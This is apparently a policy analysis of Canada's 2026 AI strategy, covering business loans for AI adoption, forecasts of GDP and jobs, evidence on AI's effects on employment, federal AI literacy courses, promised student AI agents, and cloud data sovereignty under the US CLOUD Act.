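Figures on take-up since June are scarce. In August, BDC (2026) announced a record $11.6 billion in financing for the past financial year and gave totals for several special programs, including $177 million in loans to help firms absorb trade shocks. It gave no figure for LIFT, which opened after that year ended. The first annual results to cover LIFT should come in 2027.

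Even full take-up would raise the national adoption rate only slightly. One percentage point is more than 10,000 businesses, so LIFT's 1,000 borrowers would add less than a tenth of a point. If BDC instead made every loan for the minimum of $25,000, it could reach 20,000 firms. Together with 4,000 of the smallest regional projects, those loans would add a little over two points, assuming none of the firms would have used AI anyway. The programs might have a larger indirect effect if other firms copy what they see working at a competitor or a customer, but the strategy contains no estimate of that effect.

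The closest precedent is the Canada Digital Adoption Program, which the government launched in 2022. It offered grants of up to $15,000 to pay an adviser for a digital plan, interest-free loans to carry out the plan, and smaller grants for selling online. The program had about $4 billion and was meant to help up to 160,000 businesses, which is the scale needed to close a 16-point gap. The government stopped taking applications in February 2024, less than two years after the launch.

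That program paid for things like online shops and business software, so it is hard to draw a lesson about AI from it. But the timing suggests that AI adoption can grow without a subsidy. The adoption rate was 6.1 per cent in the spring after the program closed to applicants, and it tripled over the next two years. The most likely explanation is better and cheaper AI tools, which would have arrived with or without a subsidy.

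BDC's main evidence for LIFT is that SMEs that used AI in 2025 were 24 per cent more productive than those that did not. But these firms chose whether to use AI, and well-run firms may be both more productive and quicker to buy new tools. Even if AI caused the whole difference, that would not show that cheap loans get more firms to use it.

Firms' own accounts of their obstacles are more informative. In spring 2026, 10.6 per cent of businesses said cost limits their use of AI, about a quarter of the share that called AI irrelevant. A cheaper loan will do little for businesses that see no use for AI. The share citing cost rises to 15.1 per cent among businesses with 20 to 99 employees, which are also the most likely to meet BDC's sales minimum and to need something bigger than a subscription. LIFT therefore looks reasonably well designed to help mid-sized firms do more with AI, but poorly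 designed to increase the number of firms using it.

The case for subsidised advice is somewhat better. Among businesses with 100 or more employees that use AI, 30.2 per cent brought in outside consultants or vendors, compared with 10.7 per cent of users with one to four employees. Larger users were also almost three times as likely to train their existing staff. Small firms may need less help, or they may be unable to afford it, in which case subsidised advice would fill a gap.

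BDC could measure LIFT's effect fairly cheaply by comparing firms just above and just below its sales cutoff. A firm with $1.05 million in sales can apply and one with $950,000 cannot, although the two are otherwise much alike. If AI use grew noticeably faster among the firms just above the cutoff, the loans would be the likely reason. Without such a comparison, the government won't be able to tell how many firms started using AI because of LIFT, even though it can count the borrowers.

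### Would 60 per cent mean much?

In a count of users, a shop owner who asks a chatbot to write product descriptions counts as much as a factory that has rebuilt its production line around AI. A government that has promised to raise the count has a reason to focus on businesses like the shop, which cost much less to win over. It could then reach 60 per cent with very little gain in wages or output.

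There is plenty of shallow use to support this objection. A quarter of workers who use generative AI applied it to almost none of their tasks, Friesen reported in July. In the Privacy Commissioner's survey, the most common use among businesses with AI was research and drafting documents, at 45 per cent, while 15 per cent used it for customer service, according to Western Standard. An opinion piece, Research Money's *Canada is measuring AI adoption before it measures understanding*, makes a related complaint: official statistics should separate using AI from understanding it. (Its author sells a method for doing so, but the distinction is still a fair one.)

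ISED seems to agree in principle that experimenting with AI is different from integrating it. The strategy reports that one in eight businesses have "formally integrated" AI, while nearly half of SME owners have experimented with it, and treats this gap as the real problem. But if the target counts any firm that has "adopted AI tools", the government could report that the gap has closed by counting firms that have only experimented.

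The best reply to concerns about shallow use is that most firms start that way, and that deeper use has so far grown too. Statistics Canada found that among businesses using AI, the share with AI-based decision-making systems rose from 5.7 per cent in spring 2025 to 13.7 per cent a year later. Because the number of AI users also grew, the share of all businesses with such systems rose nearly fourfold, from about 0.7 to 2.6 per cent, while the overall adoption rate grew by a little more than half. Both shares are small and come from a sample, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but the direction is encouraging.

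This reply is stronger today than it will be near 2034. The last firms to adopt AI will include many that called it irrelevant for years, and they are the most likely to use it only once a month for an email. A second measure would show whether that is happening. It could be the share of businesses that changed their training or staffing because of AI, which is now 44.4 per cent of those using AI, or about 8.5 per cent of all businesses. A firm that retrains its staff has usually decided that AI matters to its work, and a government would find it much harder to raise this share than the adoption rate by handing out subscriptions.

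## What would the strategy do for the economy and for jobs?

The size of the government's economic forecast is plausible, but ISED has not published the calculations behind it. The forecast 3 per cent rise in output by 2031 is within the range economists expect from AI, and much of it could come without the strategy. The forecast of up to 250,000 new jobs appears to leave out the jobs AI would eliminate. AI has caused few layoffs in Canada so far, but it may be making jobs harder to get, especially for young people.

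### Where does the $200 billion come from?

ISED promises to support "a 3 percent increase in GDP, representing nearly $200 billion in GDP gains", but the two figures don't match. GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Canada's is about $3.3 trillion, and 3 per cent of that is about $100 billion, roughly half the stated gain. If growth and inflation together add 4 per cent a year, GDP will be about $4 trillion in 2031, and $200 billion would still be 5 per cent of it.

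The most likely explanation is that the dollar figure adds up several years of gains. Hemmadi and Osman describe it as a cumulative gain by 2031. Suppose AI makes GDP 0.6 per cent higher in the first year, 1.2 per cent higher in the second, and so on up to 3 per cent in the fifth. Those gains add up to 9 per cent of one year's GDP, or about $300 billion.

That is now too much, but economists often forecast in an earlier year's prices, which makes the totals smaller. *From Hype to Output* (Wyonch 2026) puts Canada's AI-related industries at $229 billion, or 10 per cent of GDP, in 2024. This implies a GDP of about $2.3 trillion, roughly what Statistics Canada reports in 2017 prices. Nine per cent of that GDP is $207 billion, close to ISED's number.

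ISED published no method for the GDP forecast. CP24's *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (2026) reports that officials told journalists at a launch-day briefing that they had modelled "a high adoption scenario" by sector to see what AI would create. If the GDP forecast comes from the same exercise, which is only a guess, it is closer to an optimistic case than a central one. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a think tank, has asked the government to break its headline projections down into their assumptions and check them against independent estimates.

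It is also unclear how much of the gain the strategy would produce. ISED writes that forecasters already expect AI to raise labour productivity (output per hour worked) by 0.3 to 1.1 per cent a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". Over five years, that compounds to between 1.5 and 5.6 per cent, and a 3 per cent gain is well inside that range. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) calls the $200 billion "additional" without explaining what it is additional to. If the 3 per cent includes gains that were coming anyway, the strategy's contribution could be close to zero.

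A gain of that size would still matter. Wyonch reports that Canadian labour productivity grew by about 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2019 and has grown more slowly since mid-2023. An extra 0.6 percentage points a year would raise the current pace by more than half.

### How do other forecasts compare?

Several forecasts put AI's benefits to Canada near $200 billion, but over very different periods. ISED cites a forecast of $187 billion a year from generative AI alone. The Conference Board of Canada's *Canada's AI Economy* (2025) forecasts up to $185 billion over two decades. The consulting firm Deloitte produced two more forecasts. One appears in the Vector Institute's *The Economic Impact of Public Investment and Growing Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*. The other, made for the federally funded industry group Scale AI, is reported in Lowey's *Widespread adoption of AI could significantly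 boost Canada's GDP and productivity* (2025).

| Forecast | Gain ($ billion) | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| ISED's strategy | nearly 200 | Total to 2031, according to Hemmadi and Osman |
| Estimate cited by ISED, generative AI only | 187 | Each year by 2030 |
| Conference Board of Canada | up to 185 | Total over two decades |
| Deloitte for the Vector Institute | 298 | Total for 2025–2035, in 2017 prices |
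| Deloitte for Scale AI, generative AI in 13 sectors | up to 78 | By 2030 |

Percentages are easier to compare. In the Vector study, Deloitte expects AI to raise labour productivity by 1.5 per cent in a decade. The government expects twice that gain in half the time. The Conference Board is far more optimistic about the long run, with a gain of 17.1 per cent. (That is hard to square with its own dollar figure, since 17.1 per cent of today's GDP is more than $500 billion a year.)

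Forecasts for the United States differ even more. Wyonch cites estimates ranging from Goldman Sachs's 1.5 per cent a year to economist Daron Acemoglu's less than 1 per cent in total over a decade. Over five years, the first would come to almost 8 per cent and the second to perhaps half a per cent.

Wyonch's main reason for caution is the "productivity J-curve". When firms adopt a major new technology, they first spend time and money on data, training and reorganisation, and measured productivity can fall before it rises. Factories had access to electricity from the 1880s, but it did not transform manufacturing until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their plants around electric motors. If AI follows this pattern, most of the gains could come after 2031. Canada also imports much of its AI hardware and software, so a good part of what firms spend on AI adds to other countries' GDP.

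But AI may well spread faster than electricity did. An accounting firm can start using a chatbot today without rebuilding its office, and the share of Canadian businesses using AI doubled between 2024 and 2025. AI systems have also improved a lot since Acemoglu published his estimate in 2024. A gain of 3 per cent by 2031 therefore seems possible, though firms would have to change how they work, not just buy subscriptions.

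### Are the 250,000 jobs a net gain?

ISED forecasts "up to 250,000 new jobs" in one part of the strategy and "over 250,000 new AI-relevant jobs" in another, so it is unclear whether 250,000 is a maximum or a minimum. Canada has about 21 million jobs, so 250,000 would be about 1.2 per cent of them.

The figure is almost certainly gross, meaning that it counts jobs created without subtracting jobs lost. A net figure would have required an estimate of the losses, but officials gave none when reporters at the launch briefing repeatedly asked how many jobs AI adoption would eliminate, Global News reported. ISED later told the outlet that the net effect on employment was highly uncertain, according to *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*.

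ISED's GDP forecast supports the same conclusion, because ISED attributes the 3 per cent gain to labour productivity. If output and output per hour both rise by 3 per cent, total hours worked stay the same. The new jobs would then have to replace old ones, unless they added output beyond the 3 per cent.

Deloitte's study for the Vector Institute may have been a source for the strategy's job forecast. The study estimates 41,500 new jobs a year, or 249,000 over the six years from 2026 to 2031. That total matches the forecast, though this could be a coincidence. Deloitte warns that its model does not capture job displacement.

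The best-known Canadian forecast of job losses is in *Understanding the Influence of AI on Employment* (2026), by Signal49 Research, formerly the Conference Board of Canada. The forecast is based on estimates of which tasks technology could do, how much productivity would rise, and how likely employers were to replace the work. It puts employment 2.6 per cent lower in 2030, a loss of about 555,000 jobs, followed by recovery and growth, according to HRD's *AI to cost Canada 555,000 jobs by 2030 before rebounding*. Federal officials neither contested nor endorsed the forecast. Subtracting the government's 250,000 jobs from the 555,000 would be a mistake, because Signal49's figure is already a change in total employment.

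Signal49 Research is much less pessimistic about the long run. Its *Going All In on Automation* (2026) models an economy that adopts AI, robots and self-driving vehicles together, and projects only 21,000 fewer jobs than its baseline by 2045. A small net loss by then wouldn't help a payroll clerk who loses her job in 2029, so Signal49 recommends retraining and stronger Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people out of work.

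### The 90,000 placements are a separate promise

The strategy also promises up to 90,000 "AI-related job opportunities" for young Canadians by 2031:

- 45,000 through the Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs;
- 35,000 through other initiatives, such as the Skills for Success Program;
- 10,000 through two programs run by Mitacs, a non-profit organisation that places students and researchers with employers.

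Many of the 90,000 places would be temporary. For example, the total would include a student who spends a summer helping a charity organise its data with AI. Most of the places would come through existing programs, and ISED does not specify how many those programs would have offered anyway.

Global News counted the 90,000 placements as part of the 250,000, but the strategy lists them as separate outcomes and does not explain whether they overlap. Melissa Lantsman, the Conservative deputy leader, compared the 90,000 with the 112,000 jobs Canada had lost since January. That comparison doesn't work well either, because the 90,000 is a count of placements over five years, while the 112,000 is a net change in employment over a few months.

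### What has AI done to Canadian jobs so far?

The most thorough Canadian study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found no sign that AI had reduced employment overall. It used Statistics Canada's monthly Labour Force Survey to follow employees from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. It sorted occupations into three groups: those where AI could do many of the tasks and might replace workers (such as data entry clerks and accountants), those where AI was more likely to assist workers (such as doctors and teachers), and those with low exposure to AI (such as chefs and electricians).

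In the group of occupations most vulnerable to replacement, employment grew by about 10 per cent for men and 5 per cent for women. Neither rate differed significantly from those in the other groups. Job vacancies in these occupations fell at about the same rate as in less exposed ones.

Employment grew more slowly among young people, by about 5 per cent for those aged 15 to 29 compared with 10 per cent for those aged 30 to 49. The younger population grew by 9 per cent over the period, so employment per young person fell by almost 4 per cent. But youth employment was similarly weak in all three groups, which suggests that AI was not the main cause. Software and web jobs may be an exception, because employment in coding-intensive occupations grew for workers aged 30 to 49 but stagnated for those under 30.

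Bank of Canada staff found stronger signs of trouble when they looked at hiring. They used the same survey but a different measure of exposure, and estimated the gap between workers in fully exposed occupations and workers in occupations with no exposure.

| Gap between full and zero exposure (percentage points) | 2015–19 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risk of being unemployed | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Chance that an unemployed person finds a job | −2.2 | −13.9 |
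| Chance that an employed person becomes unemployed | 0.0 | 0.1 |

No real occupation is at either extreme of the 100-point exposure scale. For two occupations 30 points apart, the gap in the chance of finding a job would have widened by about 3.5 percentage points instead of 11.7. That is still noticeable, though the rate at which people moved from work into unemployment rose almost not at all. The two studies are compatible because total employment responds slowly when employers stop hiring but keep their existing staff.

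The Bank's staff caution that the pandemic, a surge in immigration and changes in global trade also affected hiring between those periods. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards (2026), an economic research group, reports that the youth job market began to decline in early 2023 and that teenagers were hit hardest, with unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds passing 20 per cent by mid-2026. AI can explain only part of this decline, since few teenagers have the office jobs that AI does best.

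Few employers report cutting jobs because of AI. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Is AI going to lead to mass unemployment and increasing inequality?* reports that 89.4 per cent of businesses that integrated AI in 2025 said it had not changed their employment. About 6 per cent of businesses using AI told Statistics Canada they had reduced employment because of it. These figures would not capture job cuts at a firm that lost business to a competitor using AI. Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon* cites the organization's own finding that employers adopting AI are more likely to cut junior roles.

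American evidence points more clearly to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP. It found that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones, leaving a gap of 19 per cent. TD Bank's research arm, TD Economics, found that Canadian workers in the most replaceable jobs had fared much better since late 2022 than Americans in similar ones. Canada may be heading the same way with a delay, or its job market may be different.

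When Global News asked why the strategy had no estimate of layoffs, ISED replied that employment "generally grew regardless of potential occupational exposure" to AI. ISED named no source, but the wording is nearly identical to Mehdi and Frenette's summary. The reply left out their findings about young workers.

### What would displaced workers get?

Unions object that the government is promoting AI at work without guaranteeing anything to the people AI displaces. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, which represents federal scientists, computer specialists and other professionals, says the strategy doesn't guarantee job protection, retraining or consultation, according to BriefGlance's *Canada's AI Strategy Lacks Worker Protections, Union Warns*. The union's president, Sean O'Reilly, wants "enforceable protections for the people expected to use these systems", quoted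 in BriefGlance's *Canada's AI Plan*.

Three months before the launch, the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE, 2026) asked in a brief to the Senate for programs for workers displaced by AI, union involvement in training, and a legal duty on employers to consult and negotiate before introducing AI. The strategy does not impose that duty, and the law firm Torys (2026) advised employers that it creates no new obligations under employment law.

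In its *Statement from CLC President, Bea Bruske, on the Federal Government’s AI strategy* (2026), the Canadian Labour Congress, the country's largest union federation, called for stronger laws and independent oversight but welcomed the government's "proactive approach".

The government wants "pro-worker" AI, designed to help people do their jobs instead of replacing them. ISED cites an OECD survey of manufacturing and finance workers in seven countries, in which 80 per cent said AI had improved their performance. The survey covered people at work, so it can't show what happened to those who had already lost their jobs. ISED also offers no test of whether a product is pro-worker, and software that helps ten clerks work faster can also let their employer keep only seven of them.

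The strategy's concrete commitments are modest. ISED will set up Workforce Alliances in six priority sectors, where governments, employers, unions, colleges and universities, and Indigenous partners will identify skills gaps and coordinate training and investment. Unions will take part, but ISED gives the alliances no power to delay or change an employer's plans. ISED will also "assess" training for mid-career workers, with the aim of expanding employer-led programs. Expanding these programs would do more for workers whose employers want to keep them than for people who have been laid off. *Ottawa to enlist advisors on AI's impact on workers* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Solomon promised unions another channel in May, when he announced that the government was about to form an AI labour advisory group.

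If the Bank of Canada's staff are right that AI's early effects show up in hiring, the 90,000 placements address the present problem better than protection against layoffs would. But they would not help a 50-year-old bookkeeper, whose risk of losing her job grows if Signal49's forecast is even half right. For workers like her, the government mainly promises that Statistics Canada will track AI's effects on the labour market, but ISED has not set a level of job losses that would trigger more help. The government could fix this by extending Employment Insurance automatically when unemployment in the most exposed occupations passes a set threshold.

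## What free AI training does the strategy offer?

The strategy offers short introductory courses of about 90 minutes for the general public, three hours for college and university students, and six chapters for schoolteachers. They look sensible as introductions, but they are far too short to retrain anyone for a new job, and there is little evidence that such courses make people trust AI or use it more. The government also promised every post-secondary student an AI agent. That would probably cost much more than the courses, and the strategy doesn't name a supplier or a budget.

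### Three courses from Amii

Solomon launched the National AI Literacy Initiative, a $13 million partnership with Amii, in Edmonton on 9 September 2026. Amii writes the courses and leads their delivery. Solomon had said in the summer that Mila and the Vector Institute would also take part, but their role was still unclear at the launch, according to BetaKit's *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative*.

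| Course | Length | Who could take it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Essentials for Students | 3 hours | Students at member colleges and universities |
| Essentials for Educators | 6 chapters | Any schoolteacher, online; the first chapter opened on 21 September and the rest were due during the fall |
| Essentials for Canadians | About 90 minutes | People served by participating community groups, if the course opened on 4 December as planned |

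The student course requires no technical background or coding. It covers what AI systems can and can't do, how to write a good prompt (the instruction a user types in), and how to check the answer for errors and bias. Amii's *Being AI-ready starts here* describes one step in which students must look up their own school's and instructor's rules on AI. Colleges can add material for particular fields, so nursing and journalism students work on different examples.

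According to the same page, the free course is open only to students whose institution has joined Amii's consortium. Amii (2026) counted 61 members in September, with more than 900,000 students in total. However, its announcement also mentions a way for students to enrol directly.

The public course is the one meant for everyone. *Minister says Canada’s national AI literacy training will go live next month* (Cole, 2026) reports that Solomon promised in November that the course would reach "every single Canadian" in December. Amii's plan is more gradual. Community organisations in cities, rural areas and remote places try the course first, and Amii uses their feedback to finish a version that anyone can take online in English or French. People with no link to one of those organisations would probably have to wait for that version.

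ISED wants public libraries to help deliver the training, especially in rural and northern areas, and CFJC Today also mentions seniors' centres. This is a good way to reach people who would never look for an AI course online. But libraries need staff who can answer questions about the material, and the strategy sets aside no money for those staff.

Adults looking for work can also use the Training Finder on Job Bank, the federal job site. It lists free and low-cost short courses, including some on AI for particular industries. The $50 million for Job Bank in Budget 2025 is mainly for an AI system that matches people's skills to vacancies, rather than for the Training Finder.

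### How far does $13 million go?

If the government spent the $13 million entirely on the million students it hopes to reach, it would spend $13 on each. Amii sells a 12-hour set of online courses for $139 a year. In September 2025, Amii received $9 million from the federal government to train nearly 5,000 energy workers, or about $1,800 per worker. Because an online course costs little to copy, $13 per student may well be enough for three hours of slides and quizzes, but it won't pay for anything close to the energy workers' training.

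The million is also a smaller step than it sounds, because Amii had already begun this work with outside funding. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave it $5 million for a program at 25 universities and colleges with 125,000 students, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. ISED writes that Amii "already trains" that many students a year, but the program's own page, Amii's *AI Workforce Readiness*, describes 125,000 a year as the goal of a program that is just being launched.

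In June, ISED promised to double the number of teachers trained, to more than 3,000. In September, the Government of Canada (2026) raised the target to more than 50,000, which Amii hopes to reach by 2031. Amii reported that month that it had already trained more than 6,600 teachers, well above the June target, and that 2,370 were using its classroom kits. ISED seems to have worked from old numbers, since the 1,000 teachers and 400 schools it credits to Amii also appear in an announcement by Amii (2025) from the previous fall.

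All of these figures count people reached. A university could "reach" 40,000 students by putting a link on its website, even if only 2,000 finished the course. The number of people who complete the course would be a much better measure.

### What is a "trusted AI agent"?

ISED promises all post-secondary students access to "trusted AI agents", which it describes as "capable, personal AI tools". While an ordinary chatbot can suggest sources for an essay, an agent could search the university library, save the ten most useful articles and block out time in the student's calendar to read them. The agent would need access to the student's accounts, so a badly chosen one could expose much more personal information than a badly chosen chatbot.

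HESA's *Canada AI Strategy and Higher Education*, a commentary from a consulting firm that specialises in universities, offers two readings of the promise. Ottawa might subsidise universities to buy accounts from a large AI company, probably an American one. American universities often use similar language for deals that give everyone on campus a ChatGPT account. Or Ottawa might pay for professors and staff to build assistants for their own subjects, which HESA would find much more interesting but thinks unlikely. HESA had heard from several sources that the promise came directly from the Prime Minister's Office, but could not tell which department would carry it out.

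A third possibility is a Canadian supplier, most obviously Cohere. On 16 July, Cohere (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with the University of Toronto. Cohere's agent platform, North, will help students and staff find information across the university's systems and handle complex tasks, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T partnership with Cohere sets the stage for responsible AI*. The federal government has since announced an investment of up to $1.6 billion in the company, according to the University of Toronto's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. This gives Ottawa a financial interest in Cohere's success, which is a reason to choose the supplier through open competition. However, the Toronto agreement is the university's own, and the strategy does not name Cohere as the national supplier.

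The September launch of the literacy initiative did not mention agents, and cost may be one reason. Canada has roughly two million post-secondary students. Agents for all of them would cost about $120 million a year at $5 a month each, or about $480 million at $20 a month, a common price for a personal AI subscription. Because the government promised only "access", it could keep its promise for far less by pointing students to free products, which most of them can already use.

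Universities Canada, which represents the country's universities, welcomed the promise of better access to trusted AI tools. Universities would have good reason to welcome it if Ottawa paid for the tools, but they could be left with a large software bill if it paid for only the first two years.

### The provinces control the classroom

Canada's constitution gives the provinces the power to make laws about education, so the federal government can pay for an AI course, put it online and invite teachers to use it, but cannot require schools to teach it. Colleges and universities also come under provincial law, and they largely decide what to teach.

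CanCode gets around this by paying non-profit groups instead of education ministries. These groups teach coding and other digital skills to children from kindergarten to Grade 12 and train their teachers. The Government of Canada (2026) wants the $30 million fifth phase to reach 1.1 million students and 76,000 teachers, at about $25 per person. That could pay for a workshop or a set of lesson plans, but not a year of instruction.

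The funding has also been unreliable. When Budget 2025 came out, Actua (2025) warned that CanCode was due to end in March 2026 and that no renewal had been announced. The renewal came only after that date, and applications opened in July, so groups that depended on the program would have had to plan their summer camps without knowing whether they could pay for them.

There is little sign so far of a provincial response to the literacy initiative. The federal announcement in September quoted three federal ministers and Amii's chief executive, but nobody from a provincial government. Much of what provinces are doing on AI in education began before the strategy. British Columbia and Quebec both published guidance for schools on using AI in 2024. Education News Canada (2026) reported that eCampusOntario, which is funded by Ontario, began releasing a free series of seven short online courses in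 February 2026.

A common national approach to schools would therefore have to be voluntary. The non-profit Digital Moment has drafted one, and in *Why a shared AI Literacy Framework matters*, Kubicek (2026) invited educators across the country to help improve it. Provinces may well prefer a document like this to one written by the federal government.

When a program relies on schools to volunteer, the best-prepared ones tend to come forward first. College and university leaders interviewed for a May report by Amii (2026) said that chances to learn about AI were often concentrated in science and technology programs or at well-funded urban institutions. The AI lead at one Ontario university said institutions were "not quite ready" to train students in AI. Free material helps a small northern college, but its staff still need to find time to teach it.

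### Do short AI courses work?

ISED expects training to make Canadians more confident with AI, and so more willing to trust and use it. The evidence is strongest for the first step, which is that people learn from the training. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence literacy course for university students with diverse study backgrounds* (Kong, Cheung and Zhang, 2021) reports that students in Hong Kong understood AI concepts better after a short course, based on tests before and after it. The study doesn't show how much they remembered a year later or whether they used AI any differently.

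Finland has the best-known national AI course. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched Elements of AI in 2018, hoping to teach the basics to 1 per cent of Finns. It passed that goal, and more than a million people worldwide have since signed up, so there is demand for a free course that explains AI in plain language. The course's effect on how Finland uses AI is much harder to show. Finnish businesses now use AI at nearly twice the EU average rate, but Finland was already one of Europe's most digital economies in 2018, and people who choose to take an AI course are probably already interested in AI.

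Knowing more about AI may make people less keen on it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who understood AI less were more open to using it, partly because it seemed magical to them. Most of this evidence compares people who already knew different amounts, so teaching someone might have a different effect. Still, it suggests a good course could make Canadians better at judging AI without making them more eager to use it. That would be a good result for citizens, but it wouldn't help meet the 60 per cent adoption target.

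Amii's own aim is closer to the citizen's. In Cole's interview *Q&A* (2026), its chief executive, Cam Linke, was asked what would make an average Canadian "AI literate". He had no specific measure and spoke instead of giving people "agency". That is a reasonable teaching goal, but it is hard to audit. Amii could get a fairly good idea of whether the public course makes a difference by opening it at some libraries a few months before others and, in the meantime, comparing how well people at both groups of libraries spot the errors in a few AI-written answers.

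Giving students AI tools does not consistently help them learn, according to a Stanford review that Education Week reported in November 2026. The promised agents may carry an extra risk because, unlike a tutor, an agent carries out tasks for the user. A student who has an agent write her lab report may learn nothing about the experiment. If the government buys agents, it should probably ask for ones that can quiz students, explain mistakes, and let instructors turn off other features for coursework.

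### Judgement or product promotion?

Some critics think the training is really meant to create customers for AI. Potts (2026) argues in *Canada's Strategy for AI Adoption Should Start by Taking Students Seriously* that the strategy treats students as "a means to an end". Heidi Tworek, who studies AI policy at the University of British Columbia, asked in The Ubyssey's *Here's what Canada's AI strategy could mean for students* why Canadians should learn to trust AI when the government could be making it trustworthy.

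Critics have some grounds for suspicion, because the student course grew out of a program that Google's charity paid for, and Google sells AI products. Some public training is more openly tied to a company. Toronto Public Library's *Apply for free online AI training* offers Indigenous, Black and other under-served residents a limited number of free places in Google's own AI course. They may well find the course useful, but it probably won't teach them when to avoid Google's products.

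Amii replies that its course applies to any AI tool and is based on a framework from UNESCO, the United Nations education agency. The course outline supports this, since it includes checking AI's answers and following an instructor's rules, which a sales pitch would leave out. Not all student groups have been hostile. CASA's *Post-Secondary Students respond to the Federal Government’s ‘AI for All’ Strategy* (2026) welcomed the focus on AI literacy, which the national student association had sought since 2024.

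The objection is therefore weak against Amii's courses, at least as Amii describes them, but much stronger against the agents. A three-hour course can stay neutral between companies, but a student who uses one company's agent for four years will know that product best when she graduates, and may well want her employer to buy it.

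## What does sovereignty mean for cloud services and data?

In AI for All, sovereignty mainly means that Canadians control the computers their important services depend on, under Canadian law. But the only definition ISED has issued since June is based on who owns a cloud company, which doesn't determine which countries' courts can demand its data. A hospital that holds its own encryption keys can protect its stored records even if it rents cloud services from an American firm, though it would still need a backup in case the firm ended its service. The strategy also treats data as a national resource, starting with $400 million for health care.

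### Four things the word can mean

A cloud service is computing that a customer rents over the internet instead of buying and running its own machines. Someone who promises a "sovereign" cloud could mean any of these:

- The data sits in Canada.
- Canadians own the machines.
- Only Canadian courts can force the company to hand over data.
- No foreign government can have the service switched off.

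A service can pass one of these tests and fail the others. An American company can store every file in Montréal and still have to comply with a US court order, and a Canadian-owned cloud can run on American software that the US government could restrict.

Beyond storage in Canada, ISED wants infrastructure "operated under Canadian control and Canadian law" and no dependence on platforms that a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. These requirements cover the last two items on the list, and Canadian ownership is one way to meet them.

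Concern about foreign suppliers cutting off service now extends from data centres to AI models. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued in mid-2026 that Canadians had overlooked the risk of losing access to the most capable models. A Canadian-owned data centre would do little to help a company whose foreign AI supplier had stopped serving Canada.

### A hospital's records in Toronto

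Suppose a Canadian hospital keeps its patient records in an American company's data centre in Toronto, and an FBI agent investigating insurance fraud in the United States wants one patient's file.

The agent can use the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that requires cloud companies under US jurisdiction to obey warrants for data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is abroad. Barry Appleton analyzes a nearly identical case and calls the server's location legally irrelevant.

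However, the agent can't browse the hospital's files freely. *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* (2025), by the law firm Osler, describes the safeguards. The agent must show a US judge probable cause that someone committed a crime within US jurisdiction, and the warrant must specify the types of data. The company can ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant if obeying it would break Canadian law. If the warrant stands, the company must hand over the file. According to the policy paper *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, no Canadian judge reviews the demand and nobody has to notify the patient.

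Canada and the United States have been negotiating an agreement on such requests since 2022. In *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind*, Khoo and Robertson (2025) warn that the agreement would let US police demand personal data directly from any provider in Canada with some ties to the United States. The two countries had not reached an agreement as of October 2025, but the CLOUD Act already applies without one.

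Osler knows of no documented case in which a foreign government obtained a Canadian enterprise's data from a cloud service. *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, relies on the absence of such cases in the reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon publish about police demands. This is only partly reassuring, because Osler also notes that such reports don't usually give figures for data stored in Canada.

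Encryption scrambles the hospital's records so that only someone with the right key can read them. If the American company holds the key, it can unscramble the file for the FBI. If only the hospital holds the key, the company can hand over only scrambled data, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require it to break the encryption. The FBI would then probably have to seek help from Canadian authorities, which would bring a Canadian court back into the process.

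Keys have two limits. Software usually has to unscramble a record to work on it, so an AI system that reads scans on the company's servers exposes them there, at least briefly. "Confidential computing", which isolates data inside the hardware while a program uses it, reduces this risk. Keys also can't keep a service running. If Washington ordered the company to stop serving the hospital, the hospital would lose access to its files on the company's servers, even though it still held the keys.

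Moving to a Canadian-owned cloud may not put the records beyond the reach of American courts either. Their reach depends on whether the company has enough links to the United States and controls the data. ITIF cites a German company that had no American office but still came under US jurisdiction because its website served American customers.

Canadian courts have also demanded data stored abroad. An Ontario judge ordered the French company OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to hand over data stored in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. In *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a Canadian privacy lawyer points out that obeying would break a French law meant to protect France's data sovereignty.

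| | US company's centre in Toronto | Same centre, but only the hospital holds the keys | Canadian-owned cloud with US business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the data? | Canada | Canada | Canada |
| Who owns the machines? | Americans | Americans | Canadians |
| Could a US warrant produce readable records? | Yes | Not from stored files | Possibly |
| Could Washington stop the service? | Yes | Yes | Less easily, by restricting chips or software |

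### What will Ottawa build, and what will it buy?

Under what ISED calls a "build-partner-buy" approach, Canada will build key capabilities at home whenever possible, and work with trusted allies or buy existing products when appropriate. ISED doesn't list which systems belong in which group, so the phrase rules out very little. In September, Solomon told the ALL IN conference that sovereignty means partnership with those who share Canada's values, not isolation (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*). White's list of partner countries in *Canada launches AI strategy to advance digital sovereignty, adoption* includes Germany and Norway, but also Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

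The government plans to build a data centre for its most secret work. *Data centre for Canada's cyber spy agency to be built in Ottawa* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the government gave notice of the project in October. The centre would be in the Ottawa area and serve the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's cyber spy agency. MobileSyrup's *Feds eyes $1.5 billion data centre in Ottawa* (2026) puts the price at $1.5 billion.

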